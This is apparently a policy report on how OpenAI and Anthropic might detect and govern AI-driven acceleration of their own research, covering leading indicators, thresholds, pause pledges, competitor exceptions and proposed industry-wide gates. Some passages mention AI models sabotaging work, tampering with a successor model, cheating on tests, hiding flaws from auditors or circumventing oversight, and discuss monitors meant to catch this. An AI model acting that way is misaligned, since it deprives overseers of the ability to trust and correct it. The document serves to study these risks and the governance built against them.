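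| Capital share of spending | Compute takes up more of the R&D budget | Easy to calculate, but commercially sensitive |
| Defects in AI-generated work | More errors get past human review | Requires the most effort |

Unlike most indicators, permission lists can change before the work does. A company that follows its own rules must change its list before AI can launch a large training run without human approval. The change has a date, involves no statistical noise and is easy for an auditor to read. The list won't change, however, if people keep the formal right to approve each run but stop checking closely. Chan and colleagues' measure of researchers' time could help by showing how long people actually spend on review.

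Financial measures are easier to calculate but harder to interpret. If a company raises its spending on research compute from $2 billion to $6 billion, and on researchers from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, the capital share of its research spending rises from 67% to 83%. That could mean AI has taken over work from people, or that the company has bought more chips to train larger models. Spending on internal use of AI is a more specific indicator. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

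A company can also forecast a model's performance before training ends. It might use the scores of smaller models or earlier stages of the same run to predict that the finished model will reach 75% on CoBench, give or take 6 points. If its warning mark is 80%, the company would know before the model is finished that it could cross the mark. This gives the company only the remaining training and testing time to prepare, perhaps a few months. To get a year's notice, it would have to forecast the performance of models it has not yet begun to train.

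If the company gives an outsider a dated forecast before each run, the outsider can also compare the forecasts with the results and see over time whether the company tends to guess too low. Redactions prevent readers from making this comparison with the forecasts Anthropic showed METR.

### Why OpenAI's leading indicator comes late

A useful indicator should lead the danger. OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent" leads only the company's other, even later test for Critical, the fivefold speed-up.

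AI can speed up research long before it does research better than people. An agent that handles routine experiments frees a good scientist to pursue more ideas, even if its own ideas are poor. Many mediocre agents can also do more work than one excellent scientist. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI researchers attributed most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. By that standard, the company is still well short of a superhuman scientist. Anthropic was in much the same position when METR estimated that its progress had nearly doubled. A test for a superhuman scientist would have given a negative result throughout that acceleration.

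Once such an agent exists, the company may have very little time left. It could run many copies of the agent at once, and those copies could start improving their successor immediately. Safeguards that take eight months to build would have to be almost finished by the day the company recognised the agent.

OpenAI could use an earlier milestone as a warning. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both dates hold, the intern comes 18 months before the researcher, which is longer than the 12-month delay in the earlier example. But OpenAI didn't state how often an intern has to succeed. A month after the announcement, its agents completed only 35% of tasks of four to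 eight hours on their own, so an evaluator with a stricter standard could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had not reached the milestone.

### Combining weak indicators

Several imperfect indicators can give a better warning together than any one of them alone. As an invented example, suppose a company checks four indicators every quarter, and a real acceleration begins in one quarter out of 20. Each indicator has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 60% chance of detecting a real acceleration in the quarter it begins, and their errors are independent. The reliability of the warning then depends heavily on how many indicators must agree.

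| Indicators needed for an alarm | False alarm within a year | Real acceleration detected in its first quarter | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 81% | 97% | 13% |
| At least two | 19% | 82% | 45% |
| At least three | 1.5% | 48% | 87% |
| All four | 0.04% | 13% | 99% |

A company that waits for three indicators will almost never raise a false alarm, but it will miss more than half of real accelerations in their first quarter, losing at least three months each time. Waiting for two indicators works much better when the first response is only to prepare. More than half of the alarms would then be false, so managers would have to expect this from the start.

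Responding to false alarms can take a modest share of a company's compute. Suppose each alarm leads to three months of extra monitoring that uses 20% of the company's compute, the overhead Constantin reported for OpenAI's new monitoring. In a year without acceleration, false alarms would use about 1% of the company's compute if it required two indicators before acting, and about 7% if it acted on any one. If each alarm instead stopped all research for three months, the company would lose five times as much compute at the same error rates.

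In practice, the errors won't be independent. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's success rates both rely on AI to judge work, so a company that used both methods with the same overly generous AI grader could get two false alarms at once. If a shared fault sets off all four indicators in 5% of quarters, the chance of a false alarm under the two-indicator rule rises from about 5% to 10% a quarter. Requiring all four indicators to go off would no longer help much, because that rule would still give a false alarm in at least 5% of quarters.

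The company should therefore choose indicators that can fail in different ways, even if some are weak on their own. It might combine METR's judgement tasks with an audited sample of work records, the permission list and forecasts for models in training. A lenient AI grader could distort the work records without affecting the permission list, and cheating by a model on a test would not change how many hours people spent checking its work.

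## Who should decide that a threshold is crossed, and what should follow?

A threshold changes nothing unless somebody declares that a company has crossed it and the declaration leads to a defined action. METR's estimate that Anthropic had nearly doubled its pace of progress did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, because only Anthropic could declare that it had crossed the threshold. The choice of who decides also affects what should follow, because the more a declaration would hurt a company, the stronger its reasons for not making one.

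### Who declares a crossing?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Under OpenAI's framework, nobody outside the company has a guaranteed role. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a model needs deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The advisory group can choose whether to ask for an independent opinion, and OpenAI may redact the results it publishes. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that whether to proceed with rapid recursive self-improvement must depend on "informed democratic choices", but its framework leaves that decision to the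 company.

This self-certification is a bigger problem for self-improvement than for biology or cybersecurity. Outside experts can test a released model's knowledge of pathogens or its hacking skills without the company's help. They can't observe how much a model speeds up research inside OpenAI, so they have much less evidence to check the company's finding against.

OpenAI relied on self-certification when it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, a decision it announced together with stronger safeguards for releasing the model. Meanwhile, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was rewriting the framework that contained the threshold. OpenAI also kept many Astra-related research workloads paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. The pause shows that a company that judges itself can make inconvenient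 decisions, although OpenAI also chose the standard that would end it.

Anthropic gives outsiders a somewhat larger role. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, describe the rules that the company adopted in February 2026. A third party checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but this doesn't establish whether the company was right about a threshold. An independent review of a risk report takes place only under two conditions:

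- The report covers a "highly capable" model, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.
- Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted".

Anthropic judges whether both conditions hold, and Williams and Freund conclude that the company will in effect be "grading its own homework". Its November determination was about the company's overall pace and expected future models, so it would not by itself have triggered a review under these rules.

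An independent evaluator would have less reason than the developer to delay a finding that would hurt the developer. But to judge how much AI is speeding up research, the evaluator needs the scores of unreleased models and details of new methods, which are commercially sensitive. METR had to leave most of its most informative evidence out of its published assessment of Anthropic.

An evaluator can publish a verdict without publishing the evidence for it. Anthropic's rules already include a version of this idea, requiring the reviewer of a redacted report to assess whether the redactions materially change its conclusions. An evaluator could announce that a company has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that a crossing can't be ruled out, and give the full reasoning to a regulator in confidence. The public would still have to trust the evaluator, and that trust would be misplaced if the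 company could hire a more lenient one the following year.

Anthropic argued in February that broader outside review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations could do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic later that year, which weakens the company's objection. Amodei has since proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea. But the industry had not agreed on basic standards for such evaluations by late September, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

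### What OpenAI and Anthropic owe after a crossing

OpenAI's guidelines list only one safeguard for a model that reaches High for self-improvement: security controls that meet the company's High standard. These controls include strict limits on access to models, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. If a model reaches High for cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company.

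It is odd that the self-improvement guidelines don't include that requirement, since a model that helps build its successor works inside the company and could tamper with the result. OpenAI partly fills the gap elsewhere in the framework. As a response to models that can act for long periods without direction, it lists a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or above in any category.

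When GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for self-improvement in November, OpenAI probably had to do little that was new, because the original Astra's hacking abilities already required equally strong security.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Another passage requires sufficient safeguards to be in place while the company develops a Critical model, so a written standard alone would not let development resume. The framework's detailed examples cover only the High standard. If OpenAI hasn't written the Critical standard by the time it reaches the threshold, it will have to do so while its most valuable research is on hold.

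Anthropic's commitment at its automated R&D threshold is much weaker. According to Williams and Freund, the company promises to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to start ambitious research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security. Another is to record the company's critical development activity, which would help investigators reconstruct what its people and AI systems had done. Anthropic writes that the goals are not hard commitments, but that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

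Until February, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Now it only recommends that developers across the industry provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. It also turned RAND Security Level 4, a security standard designed to stop states from stealing model weights, into an industry recommendation.

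| Trigger | What should follow | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High for self-improvement | Security controls at the High standard | Commitment |
| OpenAI, Critical for self-improvement | A halt until Critical safeguards are specified, and sufficient safeguards during development | Commitment |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Work on the relevant Roadmap goals | Commitment to pursue them, but not to achieve them |
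| Anthropic, automated R&D | A strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely | Recommendation to the industry |
| Anthropic, highly capable model with a heavily redacted report | Independent review of the report | Commitment |

Anthropic's declaration in November therefore committed it mainly to goals it had already published. The rules that Williams and Freund describe did not require the company to delay pretraining its next model. Amodei chose to delay it by six weeks.

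### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It removed this language in version 3.0. The commitment had always been conditional. The 2023 policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that in that case it would make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

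Anthropic's previous policy started from strong future safeguards, which the company could weaken if competitors didn't match them. The new policy starts from weaker ones, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard that it can adopt at a similar cost. The safeguards already in place did not change.

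Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, doesn't think a responsible company should stop while less careful ones continue. He also thinks the old pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. The company knew that declaring certain thresholds crossed would force it to pause or slow down alone, so people felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models hadn't crossed them. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't believe it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

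Karnofsky's other main argument concerns what he calls a grey zone, in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't convincingly show that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its protections against weapons misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing alone during such a period would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

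This is a serious problem for early thresholds, because a warning that comes a year before the danger will almost always fall in the grey zone. That is a good reason not to attach a long pause to a warning threshold, but a weaker reason to remove the pause from a danger level, where a company should have more evidence and waiting to act is more dangerous.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think honesty about this is better than a promise the company would break. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on the exception, it would also have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

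Williams and Freund still see drawbacks. A pause would be a credible signal of danger and might push governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway won't have the same effect. Companies that copied Anthropic's policy might drop their own pledges without adopting its new reports. Some people have also lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe that the pledge was firm. And if the underlying problem is that no company can stop alone without putting itself at a disadvantage, Williams and Freund think Anthropic should do more to push for regulation.

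A company that drops its pledge to pause also needs a lower threshold. In the earlier example with a danger level of 5x, a company that stopped as soon as it recognised the warning could set its threshold at about 3.3x, while one that carried on as it built its safeguards had to set it at 1.8x. Anthropic should therefore have adopted a lower threshold when it dropped the pledge. Instead, it removed the entry-level researcher threshold at the same time, and in July it made the remaining one harder to reach.

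### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI still promises to halt at Critical, but section 4.3 of its framework lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer creates a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then adjust the safeguards only if:

- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
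- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this.

The public acknowledgement is valuable because it prevents OpenAI from quietly lowering its safeguards. But OpenAI doesn't say how much more protective its safeguards must remain. If several companies adopted the same rule, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

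The exception also makes less sense for self-improvement than for biological weapons. If a rival has already released a model that helps novices make a known pathogen, a terrorist can use that model, so OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm. A second company with a self-improving system creates a separate danger. Suppose each of two companies has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost twice the risk from one company. OpenAI would struggle to argue honestly that building a self-improving system after a rival had done so didn't meaningfully increase the risk.

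OpenAI would also find it difficult to confirm a competitor's position. It can test a competitor's released model, but it would need the competitor's secret data to establish that AI has sped up the competitor's research fivefold. If OpenAI does insist on confirming this "rigorously", it could rarely use the exception in this category.

### When will a lone developer stop?

A simple game with two companies shows why a company might continue even if it would prefer everyone to stop. The table gives invented payoffs for one company, depending on what it and its rival do. In one version the company mainly values being ahead, and in the other it worries enough about the danger that it would rather pause if its rival does too.

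| Choices | Company that values the lead | Company that fears the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| It continues, the rival pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses, the rival continues | 0 | 0 |

A company that values the lead does better by continuing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. If both companies reason this way, they get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had by pausing together. A promise to pause doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1 for continuing would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival does.

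A company that fears the danger has reason to pause if it is confident enough that its rival will pause too. Suppose pausing is worth 3 if the rival also pauses and 0 if it doesn't, while continuing is worth 2 if the rival pauses and 1 if it doesn't. If the rival pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average and continuing is worth 1 + p, so pausing is better when p is above one half. Shared measurements and outside inspections could raise p above that level without any penalty for continuing.

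OpenAI described its own position similarly in its November 2026 proposal on human control, complaining that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. It cited its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which came at "a real competitive cost".

That pause and Anthropic's later delay show that a company will sometimes stop alone. But Anthropic's delay was planned for about six weeks, and OpenAI was releasing new models again by November. A company that had to halt for eight months to build safeguards would lose much more.

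Some companies may not want a joint pause. Karnofsky doesn't consider today's situation a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some developers close behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. Suppose such a company values a joint pause at 0.5, less than the 1 it gets when everyone continues. It has no reason to sign an agreement, and if its rivals paused, only a penalty above 3.5 would make it stop too. Better information won't change that company's mind, so stopping it would take a law or other outside pressure.

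### Proposals for gates that bind everyone

OpenAI's proposals moved closer to binding rules during the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international technical standards, which the existing network of national AI safety institutes would help to develop. InfoCom reports that these would include common measurements of progress towards self-improvement, rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, and shared procedures for reporting incidents. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI also wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today and that companies shouldn't pursue it until they can do it safely.

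An automatic review could shorten the recognition lag. If a review had to begin within a week of AI leading half of a company's research, for example, managers couldn't spend months debating whether the evidence justified one. But a review is a gate only if a bad result stops something. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the standards would not automatically create licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements. Each government would decide whether to put them into law. In terms of the game, the September proposal would mainly help companies that are willing to stop if others do.

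In another policy document that month, OpenAI called for global standards on "when and how development should slow or stop". Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on 22 November, urging developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold. Under the perplexity thresholds that the company proposed on 30 November, developers would mainly have to demonstrate at the first threshold that people can still monitor the model reliably, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

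Suppose the standard requires monitors to catch 95% of the sabotage attempts that testers stage. A company whose monitors catch only 80% would have to stop before the threshold and improve them. It would not need to prove how fast its research was going, and it could not start the next stage on a promise to finish the safeguards later. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, because the company could not proceed while there was uncertainty about the safeguards.

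OpenAI hasn't settled who would decide whether a company had met the standards, though it acknowledges that applying them will require judgement. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki has suggested voluntary policies may need to become mandatory standards, possibly involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies. If companies judged the demonstrations themselves, they would still be certifying themselves, but under shared rules.

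A gate could also depend on whether people still understand the research. In a comprehension audit, outside auditors would select recent changes that AI systems had made to the training process. They would ask the responsible staff to explain each change, without AI help, and to predict what would happen if it were removed. A failure would block the next large training run, or any increase in the models' authority over research, until the staff passed.

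Auditors could make the result less subjective by planting flaws in AI-written work. Suppose they plant 20 and require the staff to find at least 16. A team that normally catches 90% of such flaws would pass about 96% of the time, while one that catches 60% would pass about 5% of the time. Auditors could publish the result without revealing any research secrets.

Such an audit could also give an early warning, because people may lose track of the research before anyone can measure how much it has sped up. But staff who know an audit is under way will probably check more carefully than usual, and a capable model could hide a flaw better than an auditor would. Unannounced audits would reduce the first problem, but they would not show whether people could find the most skilfully hidden flaws.

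Someone would also have to decide when these audits should begin, and the Institute for Security and Technology's project on governing self-improving AI could help with that decision.

### What the law requires inside companies

Current law mostly requires companies to assess and report risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53) requires regular reports on catastrophic risk, which Williams and Freund describe as quarterly. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act expects developers to produce safety and security reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet its duties under both laws. The company applies its risk procedures to the models it has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. A model that doubled the pace of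 research while following every instruction might not raise that concern. Neither law sets a research speed-up at which a company must stop. OpenAI has called for a law that would make AI companies publicly disclose their progress towards self-improvement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Such a law would give outsiders regular evidence that a threshold was approaching, but the company would still decide whether to stop.
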